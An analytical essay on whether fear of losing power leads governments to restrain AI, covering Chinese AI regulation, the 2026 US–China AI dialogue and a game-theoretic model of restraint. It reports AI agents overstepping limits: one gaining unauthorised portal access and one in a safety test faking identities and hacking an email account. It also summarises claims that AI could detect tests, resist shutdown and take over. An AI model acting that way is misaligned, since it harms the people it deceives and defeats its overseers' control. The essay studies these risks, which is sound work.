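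Scholars have usually described the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a grand bargain, which most states accept because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel, which the nuclear powers impose on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two in a game-theoretic model. In the model, a few states want the bomb whatever others do, so the superpowers have to coerce them. Coercion takes substantial resources, and the superpowers can manage it only if most states comply willingly. Those states comply because they expect the superpowers to stop their neighbours from getting the bomb.

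The superpowers also have to act together. If only one of them held back its allies, it would bear the whole burden and the other could take advantage. In Coe and Vaynman's account, both became willing to collude after seeing what happened when allies got the bomb. France became more independent within NATO, the Western military alliance, and China quarrelled openly with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman document the collusion in the treaty's negotiation, and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules support their predictions. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found.

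The historian Leopoldo Nuti questions this account of the motive in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). He points out that in the late 1950s Washington preferred to share some nuclear weapons with its NATO allies rather than collude with Moscow against them. He thinks Washington changed course mainly because the Soviet Union could now strike American territory, which made it urgent to avoid war and keep control of every weapon. He also thinks Moscow worried far more about West Germany than about China. Nuti's explanation accounts better for the timing, since French and Chinese ambitions were already known in the 1950s. It is compatible with the claim that the two governments colluded once they had decided to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

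Preventing nuclear proliferation may not require two superpowers to collude. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, find that American efforts against proliferation grew stronger after the Soviet collapse, because states that resisted pressure could no longer play one superpower off against the other. Prevention is harder with several rivals. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 policy brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that held the nonproliferation regime together.

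On either account of the treaty's origins, the superpowers were motivated by power between states. They wanted to keep their hold on allies and avoid a nuclear war, and neither feared that its own citizens would build a bomb and overthrow the government. Like the Brussels Act, the treaty sets one rule for those who have the weapon and another for those who do not, but those without it are foreign governments instead of colonial subjects.

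### What the parties kept for themselves

The governments that drew up these four agreements all kept the technology themselves. German princes kept their official newspapers, colonial armies kept their rifles, and the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits its parties to negotiate on disarmament, but the world's stock of nuclear weapons kept growing for almost two decades afterward, to about 70,000.

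The broadcasting treaty is a partial exception because it limited the parties' own conduct. It covered state radio stations as well as private ones, so a government that joined gave up one use of its own transmitters. It could keep the transmitters, however, and still aim them at anyone outside the treaty. The treaty was also the least effective of the four agreements.

Elsewhere, states have limited weapons they already had or could have built. The Quincy Institute's counterexamples include New START, whose term ended in February 2026, and two agreements from 1972. SALT I froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred each side from building a nationwide missile defence. In 1922, five naval powers had agreed to limit their battleships, and some scrapped ships to comply.

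Governments agreed to limit battleships and missile shields because they feared one another. These weapons are of little use against a crowd, so limiting them did not make any ruler less secure at home. Limiting rifles or censorship would, so a ruler who fears his subjects wants to keep them.

The early rules on bullets had an exemption that suited imperial governments. In 1868 European states renounced small explosive projectiles, and in 1899 several of them renounced bullets that expand in the body, but both promises applied only in wars between the parties. A government could still use such ammunition in colonial campaigns against opponents who had not signed.

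The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 comes closest to a ban in the strict sense. It forbids every party to develop or possess biological weapons, and the United States had already given up its programme in 1969. But the convention has no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it.

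## What governments have done about AI so far

A government can control what AI systems produce and who may offer or use them, much as earlier governments controlled presses and copiers. It can also limit how capable the systems become, for example by restricting the computing power used to train a model or by stopping a laboratory from building its next one. Controlling content and users is enough for a ruler who fears what other people might do with AI, but a ruler who fears the AI itself would also need to limit its capabilities.

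Governments have done a great deal to control AI content and users but very little to limit AI capability. China has the most detailed rules and is the easiest place to look for signs that a government is regulating AI to keep power.

### China's rules on generative AI

China's main AI rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and lists what their systems must not generate. The list starts with incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and later includes separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information.

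In China, AI providers are legally responsible for whatever their models write. If a model generates something illegal, the company must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. If a user does something illegal with the service, the company must warn them or cut them off, keep a record and report them. Companies therefore have to supervise their own customers, much as Soviet institutes paid someone to sit by the copier.

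The registration rule is the best evidence of motive. Under Article 17, a provider must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase taken from a 2018 regulation on forums, microblogs, chat groups and similar services. A company therefore has to register if its service could influence or mobilise people, however powerful its model is. The rule covers a mediocre chatbot for the general public but not a far stronger model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, because Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A government worried mainly about the AI itself would be unlikely to exempt the stronger model.

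Registration has not kept many companies out. The regulator counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, and Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported more in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer and autumn of 2026.

A technical document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, explains what a company has to test before it registers. It lists 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright. The company writes its own test questions, which have to cover these risks, and its model has to reach fixed marks:

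| What the company tests | Minimum number of questions in the bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers permitted questions | 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The permitted questions must include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a chatbot that avoided politics would fail. The government wants chatbots to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, an approach closer to licensing printers than to banning the press. Companies must also sample their training data and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. None of these requirements covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist being switched off. A national standard based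 on the document took effect in November 2025.

The penalties were mild at first. A draft of April 2023 proposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the final version dropped them and referred to existing laws. It also dropped a duty to retrain a faulty model within three months. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to block prohibited content to 10 million yuan. They also added an article on AI that provides for state support for research, training data and computing power, and for better monitoring of risks.

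The list of forbidden political content and the test for registration reflect the Communist Party's aim of staying in power, but China's AI rules have other aims too. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data, which helps against fraud as well as political rumours. In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people, which would require a person to take over the conversation when a user talks of suicide. In the first stage of an enforcement campaign in 2025, the regulator acted against more than 3,500 AI products. Its examples included apps that undress people in photographs and services that clone voices without consent, which most governments would want to stop.

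### China's support for AI and its warnings about it

The Chinese government is trying to spread AI as quickly as it can. Its 2017 development plan set a goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" policy that targets more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets suggest that the government has no general fear of AI, and they are consistent with it expecting to control how people use the technology, as it already does with the internet. Its police also benefit from tools such as facial recognition.

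Chinese officials have also warned about losing control to AI for several years. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, describes a future risk that AI could acquire resources by itself, replicate, seek power and try to take control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

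These documents describe the danger plainly, but they are not binding. A Chinese company that lets its chatbot criticise the party can lose its licence to operate, while one that trains a model able to replicate itself breaks no specific rule. The government may think self-replicating models are still a distant danger, or it may be unwilling to slow Chinese companies while American ones are ahead.

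### Rules tied to what models can do

The European Union has gone further in regulating models by their capability. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code published in July 2025 to help companies comply lists loss of control as one of four risks they should assess. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but it cannot stop an American or Chinese laboratory from training one at home.

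In the United States, President Biden ordered companies in October 2023 to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. California has since adopted a law that, from January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, including some in which they lose control of a model.

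Under all of these rules, a company can train a model of any size if it completes the required paperwork and tests. The officials who wrote the rules gave safety as their reason, and nothing in the rules suggests that they feared losing office to a rival with better AI.

### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

Limits on AI capability would have to bind both the United States and China, because neither is likely to accept them alone. In 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The two governments began serious talks about AI in 2026. Analysts cited by The Standard thought that Xi and Trump shared fears of autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and bioweapons designed with AI.

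Trump visited Beijing in May. He and the Chinese president agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman cited in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Public alarm grew over the summer. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a reposted news report, mentions an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. It also mentions an Anthropic model that invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, then left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI.

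The first session of the dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in New York and Washington. China's Commerce Ministry (2026), in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, named Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as the dialogue's leaders. The ministry placed the dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, which also covered tariffs, coal and farm products in that round. Negotiators can therefore easily trade a concession on AI for one on another issue.

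Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi's phrase was almost identical to the one in China's 2023 initiative, but he was now using it at a summit with an American president. The Business Times says this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

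The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a reference to AI far beyond human ability (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews quotes beside the American one, calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

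Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. These could include a cyberattack by criminals using AI, or an AI system that its developer can no longer stop.

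*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese piece on the plans for November, dealt with loss of control more directly. It was published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, and draws on an unnamed person involved in the Chinese negotiations. It suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. Its examples include models that escape. Rules like these would deal with the AI itself, though only after something had gone wrong. The piece also calls for including more countries in AI discussions.

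The American government opposes anything resembling international regulation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan).

Bessent set out American aims for the next round of dialogue with China in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Exchanging testing methods could improve safety in both countries, but it would not oblige either to hold back a model that failed the tests.

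Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump rejected global AI regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi repeated that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. It uses "super intelligence" in reporting Trump's words and the ordinary Chinese word for AI in reporting Xi's.

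The following day, Bessent announced what he called an important agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second, narrower version would allow automated air defences and perhaps small strikes. He did not say in either version what a human has to do to be "involved", so an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice might count.

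Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions, so the public evidence for this agreement comes from one side. The Chinese government may well accept it, since it is compatible with Xi's general statement and with the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work. Even a precise version would limit how armies use AI but not how capable they make it.

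It is unclear whether the second session of the AI dialogue took place in November as planned. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and Xinhua lists He Lifeng among those present, so the two men may have discussed AI there, but Xinhua does not describe the meeting as a session of the dialogue. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) still described the next session as scheduled for that month. Neither government seems to have announced that the session was held, and they have published no definition of an incident, reporting deadline or testing standard. In Shenzhen the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the two countries' relationship as a whole. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

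Abiri points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such requirements would come closer to controlling capability, though a laboratory could still build the system and use it privately.

### What American officials fear

American officials talk mostly about China. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using in cyberattacks. That fear leads to a race, because a government that sees a rival's AI as the danger has reason to restrict the rival and encourage its own companies.

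American controls on AI chips follow this reasoning. They restrict some states and not others, as the colonial powers' rules on rifles did, and they leave American companies free to buy as many chips as they can afford. Trump surprised many people in December 2025 by signalling that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to China, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, but in November 2026 Bessent said it was still the most advanced one Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that they had ordered few because they wanted to make their own. The Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, including for data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power.

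CSIS puts the American lead in the most advanced models at months rather than years. A lead this small makes each government more reluctant to pause, because a few months' delay could reverse their positions.

The government has also clashed with a private company over who controls military AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Officials said they could not let a contractor decide how the armed forces operate. Their concern resembles a ruler's concern for his own power, but it led the government to demand more access to AI, with fewer limits.

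Fear of what the public hears from AI plays a smaller part in American policy than in Chinese policy. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of political neutrality, as opposed to what he called "woke AI". The order covers only government purchases and does not forbid anyone to publish or use other models. But a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust its product for everyone.

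Bessent has raised the fear in his speeches that AI could escape human control. Trump has called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews. Bessent's incident channel and his remarks about human judgement suggest that some in the administration take the danger more seriously, or at least want to be told if something goes wrong in China. Fear of China has led to export controls, while the response to fears of losing control of AI has so far been talks and an agreement to exchange warnings.

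### Russia's fear of foreign models

Russia's government also worries about foreign AI, but it emphasises culture and opinion. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, he complained that Western search engines and generative models ignored or cancelled Russian culture, and said Russia could not accept a foreign monopoly in this field. Two years later, at the same annual conference, he said Russia needed its own language models because such models shape how people see the world.

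Putin was partly describing a threat to his rule, since Russians using a chatbot trained abroad may read a different account of the war in Ukraine from the one on state television. He also has ordinary economic and military reasons to avoid dependence on American or Chinese companies. His response to both concerns is to build more AI at home. A ruler who fears foreign models' influence on his people does not need to make his own models less capable.

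### What public statements can show about motive

Xi may be sincere when he asks for AI to stay under human control. Chinese officials have used the phrase since 2023, in technical documents as well as in speeches to foreigners, and they put loss of control on the proposed agenda for November. Xi's party insists on controlling the army, the press and the internet, so he has obvious reasons to dislike a technology that might be beyond anyone's control.

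He may also be bargaining. The Chinese government wants the United States to relax its chip controls, and it can gain a reputation for responsibility without giving up much. Putting AI into the trade talks makes this more plausible. But a government can bargain over something it sincerely fears, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

A third possibility is that calls for restraint are meant to slow a rival. People in both the United States and China have made this accusation. Trump thought the warnings helped China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fearmongering meant to help the United States. Amodei had argued both for cooperating with China and for preventing it from becoming the dominant AI power. Who would benefit from a slowdown depends on its terms. A freeze on the largest models would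 hurt the leader most, whereas a limit on chips would preserve the lead of whoever already has more.

Private documents, such as Andropov's secret letter about telephones, are better evidence of motive than speeches. No comparable document on AI from Xi, Trump or Putin is public, so the best substitute is actions that require some sacrifice. The Chinese government already burdens companies with tests, registration and delays to keep political control, so its concern about what chatbots say is real. Neither the Chinese nor the American government has made a leading company give up a more capable model for fear of losing control of it. This doesn't prove that their leaders are insincere about that danger, since a government that fears it may still refuse to stop alone.

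## The argument that fear of losing power could restrain AI

Governments that won't restrain AI on their own might act together if they all fear the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks they all fear an AI takeover. Since leaving Google in 2023, he has made this argument to Chinese and American audiences.

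### Hinton's claim

Hinton told a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that "people cooperate when interests are aligned" (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). He argued that no country wants AI to take over, so any country that found a good way to prevent it would gladly tell the others. But he thinks the United States and China will compete fiercely over cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and faked election videos, according to Stellar Moments' notes on a BBC interview. He compares takeover to nuclear war, which the Americans and Soviets worked together to prevent while opposing each other on nearly everything else.

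Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, applies the argument to the Chinese government. Newsio (2024) quotes him as saying that even if the United States did not exist, Beijing would have a reason not to build such AI, "because they want to be in control".

Hinton's proposal in Shanghai was more modest. Each country would do its own research on making AI benevolent and share the results. A government loses little by sharing this research, because it is safer if its rival's AI is under control too. It would lose far more by giving up a powerful model, so governments might share safety methods and still refuse to hold back.

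By autumn 2026 Hinton wanted more than shared research. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, and *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) puts him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. But in an October interview summarised in *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), he said that AI development would not stop, because AI is too useful in science and medicine and there is too much money in it. He wanted companies to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with new medicines. Hinton supports restraint, but he has not predicted that fear will make rulers give up building AI.

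### Harari's claim

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators have a special reason to fear AI. In an interview with Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but that generals, governors and relatives overthrew, killed or manipulated dozens of them. He advises dictators, "Don't rush to embrace AI," because a dictator who relies on it takes on a subordinate that may be far more powerful than he is.

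He also thinks a dictatorship is easier for an AI to capture than a democracy. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors, the press and large companies. In a dictatorship, it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual", he says in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*.

Research on modern dictatorships supports the historical part of this argument. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders removed about two-thirds of them.

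The comparison with democracies is less certain. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who developed a standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, expects a hostile AI to recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Democracies have many such people, and they can disagree in public. An AI might therefore find a democracy easier to divide than a dictatorship, even though the dictatorship might be easier to capture from the top.

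Harari's warning is also mainly about giving AI authority. He told Spotmedia that a single computer deciding to take over the world was extremely unlikely. A dictator could follow Harari's advice by keeping AI away from important decisions and still let his laboratories build more powerful models.

### Five premises

Neither man sets out a complete argument that fear of losing power will lead to international restraint. Such an argument needs five premises:

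1. Advanced AI could take power from any ruler.
2. Rulers will believe this in time to act.
3. They value keeping power above what they could gain from AI.
4. Each of them prefers joint restraint to a race.
5. Each can detect cheating by the others.

The last is about verification, which is largely a technical problem. The others depend on what AI can do and on what rulers believe and want.

### Could AI take power from any ruler?

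Christiano gave one of the most alarming estimates in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots". Donald Trump would then be no more able to stop them than an ordinary person would be to stop the American military. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

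Hinton expects AI to seek power mainly because power is useful for almost any goal. An AI agent given a task will set itself smaller goals, or subgoals. It can do more if it has more control, and nothing if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to seek control and avoid being switched off even if nobody told it to. Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after briefing American senators, Hinton warned that such subgoals could make an AI want to get rid of people. He does not think an off switch would help. He told the American broadcaster PBS that a superintelligent AI would talk the person in charge of the switch out of using it. A Chinese translation of the interview appears in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026).

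In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude, acting as an agent, invented identities to get malicious code approved. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), it also hacked the software maintainer's email. This is good evidence that an agent may lie and break into accounts to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that AI could defeat a government, which has soldiers and police and can cut off the electricity.

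Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has argued that the danger is small. According to Hinton's interviewer in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), LeCun objected that language models did not understand the physical world and could not plan, and that someone would have to design bad intentions into them. The objections about ability have become less convincing. Hinton told PBS that AI now writes almost all the code at Anthropic and is better at mathematics than nearly all mathematicians. The Claude agent also deceived people without being designed to, though deceiving someone to finish a task is not the same as wanting to rule.

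Fei-Fei Li, a leading researcher in computer vision, agrees that AI poses urgent risks but thinks talk of extinction is exaggerated and distracts policymakers. Hinton replied that experts who gave up jobs to warn the public deserve more trust than company owners who want to avoid regulation. Giving up a job is evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right. Hinton's reply also doesn't address Li's claim about what policy should concentrate on. Experts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, debated a question similar to Li and Hinton's in *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

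Even experts who take the danger seriously disagree about its size. In 2025 Hinton put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 per cent over 20 years and called such numbers "gut feelings". Fortune quotes him putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent, which he called a "wild guess". Christiano's figure is more than twice as high for a much shorter period. Hinton has also revised his forecasts in both directions. In 2016 he expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, and he now says he was wrong by about a factor of three. But he used to think superintelligence was ten or twenty years away, and now thinks it may be only a few.

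### Will rulers believe it in time?

Rulers are paying more attention to AI risk than they used to. Concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* notes that on 16 July Xi had called for measures to prevent AI risks. According to Chang and Hsiao's *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance*, Hinton thinks many Chinese officials understand the danger better than Western politicians do, partly because so many trained as engineers. He bases this partly on conversations in Shanghai, where his hosts had invited him to speak about AI's dangers.

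He has less confidence in Washington. In July 2025 he said "rational" nations should find cooperation fairly easy but it might be "difficult" for the current American administration, according to News Sniffer's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*. Briefing the senators made him slightly more hopeful, but he pointed out that those who came were already more worried than most of their colleagues.

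They may not have long to persuade the others. Hinton thinks governments may have only a year or two to prepare. Christiano thinks AI could go from having fairly moderate effects to being "superhuman" in a few months. After Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, four months passed before its first session.

Rulers may also get no clear warning. Christiano points out that AI systems can detect tests and change their behaviour, so a dangerous system might appear safe. If a government then tried to shut it down, the system could spread confusion about whether it, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble. Abdülhamid's officials could easily imagine how conspirators would use a telephone, but no ruler has seen an AI take over a country. A ruler who waits to see that happen will be too late to prevent it.

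### Do rulers value power above what AI offers?

Rulers have given up useful technologies to protect their power, as Abdülhamid did with telephones, and AI could threaten them far more. An AI takeover might kill a ruler as well as depose him. If he believes AI would replace him, no amount of economic growth will make up for losing power.

But rulers also accept some risk of losing power for a gain. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, one ruler accepted a one-in-ten chance of losing power in return for a fifth more income. Some of the gains from AI also help a ruler stay in power, for example by giving him a stronger army. If he fears a foreign enemy more than he fears the AI, he will build it to keep power, which is also why other rulers banned presses. Trump has said that America will win the AI race, and *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, a column in The New York Times,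 assumes that Xi feels the same about China.

Fear of losing power also applies more to a dictator than to an elected leader. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so he has to give up power whether or not anyone builds a dangerous AI. He may still want to protect his life, his country or his party, but he has less personal power to lose than Xi, who has no term limit.

### A game between two rulers

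A simple game, with invented numbers, can illustrate when two rulers would choose restraint. Each ruler either builds advanced AI or holds back. Keeping power is worth 100 to each. If only one builds, he gains an extra 50 from his lead and the other loses 50. If both build, neither gets a lead. But if either builds, AI takes over with probability *p* and both rulers lose everything.

Suppose a ruler expects his rival to hold back. If he holds back too, he gets 100 for certain. If he builds, he gets 150 with probability 1 − *p*. Building is better only if 150(1 − *p*) is more than 100, which means *p* is less than one third.

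Now suppose he expects his rival to build. One builder is enough to create the danger, so he faces it whatever he does. He gets 100(1 − *p*) if he builds and 50(1 − *p*) if he holds back, so he will build unless disaster is certain.

| Chance of takeover, *p* | He builds alone | Both hold back | Both build | He holds back alone | How sure he must be that his rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
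| 20% | 120 | 100 | 80 | 40 | He builds even if certain |
| 40% | 90 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 75% |
| 50% | 75 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 80% | 30 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 13% |

At every risk in the table, both rulers do better if both hold back than if both build. At a 20 per cent risk, though, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because each can do better still by cheating, so an agreement that nobody enforces will break down. If the rival could detect cheating at once and start building too, the cheater would get 80 instead of 120 and would do better to keep the agreement.

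If both rulers put the danger above one third, joint restraint is stable, because neither gains by breaking it. But a race is also stable, because neither gains by dropping out alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think the American–Chinese competition over AI already has this form, because cooperation would bring both countries larger gains. But in the game, this is true only if both rulers think the danger is high enough.

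Hinton's estimate of 20 per cent is below one third, and Christiano's of 50 per cent is above it. Their figures cover different periods and describe the world as a whole rather than a single decision to build, so we can't use them directly in the game. Still, a ruler who consulted both men could reasonably decide either to cheat on an agreement or to keep it.

The threshold also depends on how much a ruler thinks he can gain. If building alone added 300 because it let him dominate his rival for good, he would break an agreement unless he thought the risk was above 75 per cent. If building alone added only 10, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent.

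Some proposals try to reduce this gain. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, to make progress reversible. Each country would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or both would put their new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. A ruler would then gain less by breaking the agreement.

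Sharing safety research, as Hinton suggests, could make restraint harder. If a shared method cut the risk from 50 to 20 per cent, a race would be worth 80 to each ruler instead of 50. But each ruler would now gain by building alone, so joint restraint would no longer be stable. In the resulting race, both rulers would be safer than in the old one but less safe than if they had both held back.

One important assumption in the game is that the gains from building cancel out when both rulers build. In reality, both countries could have better medicine and higher incomes. If a race that ended safely were worth 120 to each ruler, both would prefer racing to joint restraint whenever they put the risk below one in six, and they would have no reason to sign an agreement.

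The other assumption is that a second builder adds no danger. If each builder brought a separate risk of takeover, a ruler who put the risk from each above one half would hold back even if his rival was building. Fear that strong could restrain him without any agreement.

### Rulers who disagree or distrust each other

The ruler who worries less can keep both from holding back. Suppose one ruler puts the risk at 50 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. The less worried ruler expects 135 from building alone, so he builds. The more worried ruler anticipates this and builds too, because holding back alone would leave him weaker and no safer.

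Two rulers who are equally worried about losing power to AI can still race each other to build it. If both put the risk at 50 per cent but each thinks the other puts it at 10, each will expect his rival to build AI and will do so himself. For fear to restrain them, each has to know what the other believes. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the US and China each see the other as the problem. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warn that the race could take humanity "off a cliff".

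Rulers cannot easily solve this problem by talking. Every ruler benefits if his rival holds back, whatever he plans to do himself, so even one who intends to build AI has a reason to say it terrifies him, and his rival has a reason not to believe him. In this respect, Trump's suspicion that warnings about AI are meant to help China is reasonable, even if the warnings are true. Test results that American and Chinese scientists can both reproduce would be more convincing than a speech.

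A worried ruler could also offer the other a concession, such as lower tariffs, in return for restraint. Suppose the concession is worth as much to the ruler who receives it as it costs the ruler who makes it. The ruler who puts the risk at 10 per cent expects 135 from building alone, so he would need a concession worth 35 to hold back. The ruler who puts it at 50 per cent expects 75 from building alone, so he would keep his side of the bargain only if the concession cost him no more than 25. No concession would satisfy both rulers unless the more worried one raised his estimate to about 57 per cent. In general, the two estimates have to average at least one third for a bargain to work, while without concessions each estimate has to be at least one third. This is one argument for discussing AI alongside trade, as the American and Chinese governments now do.

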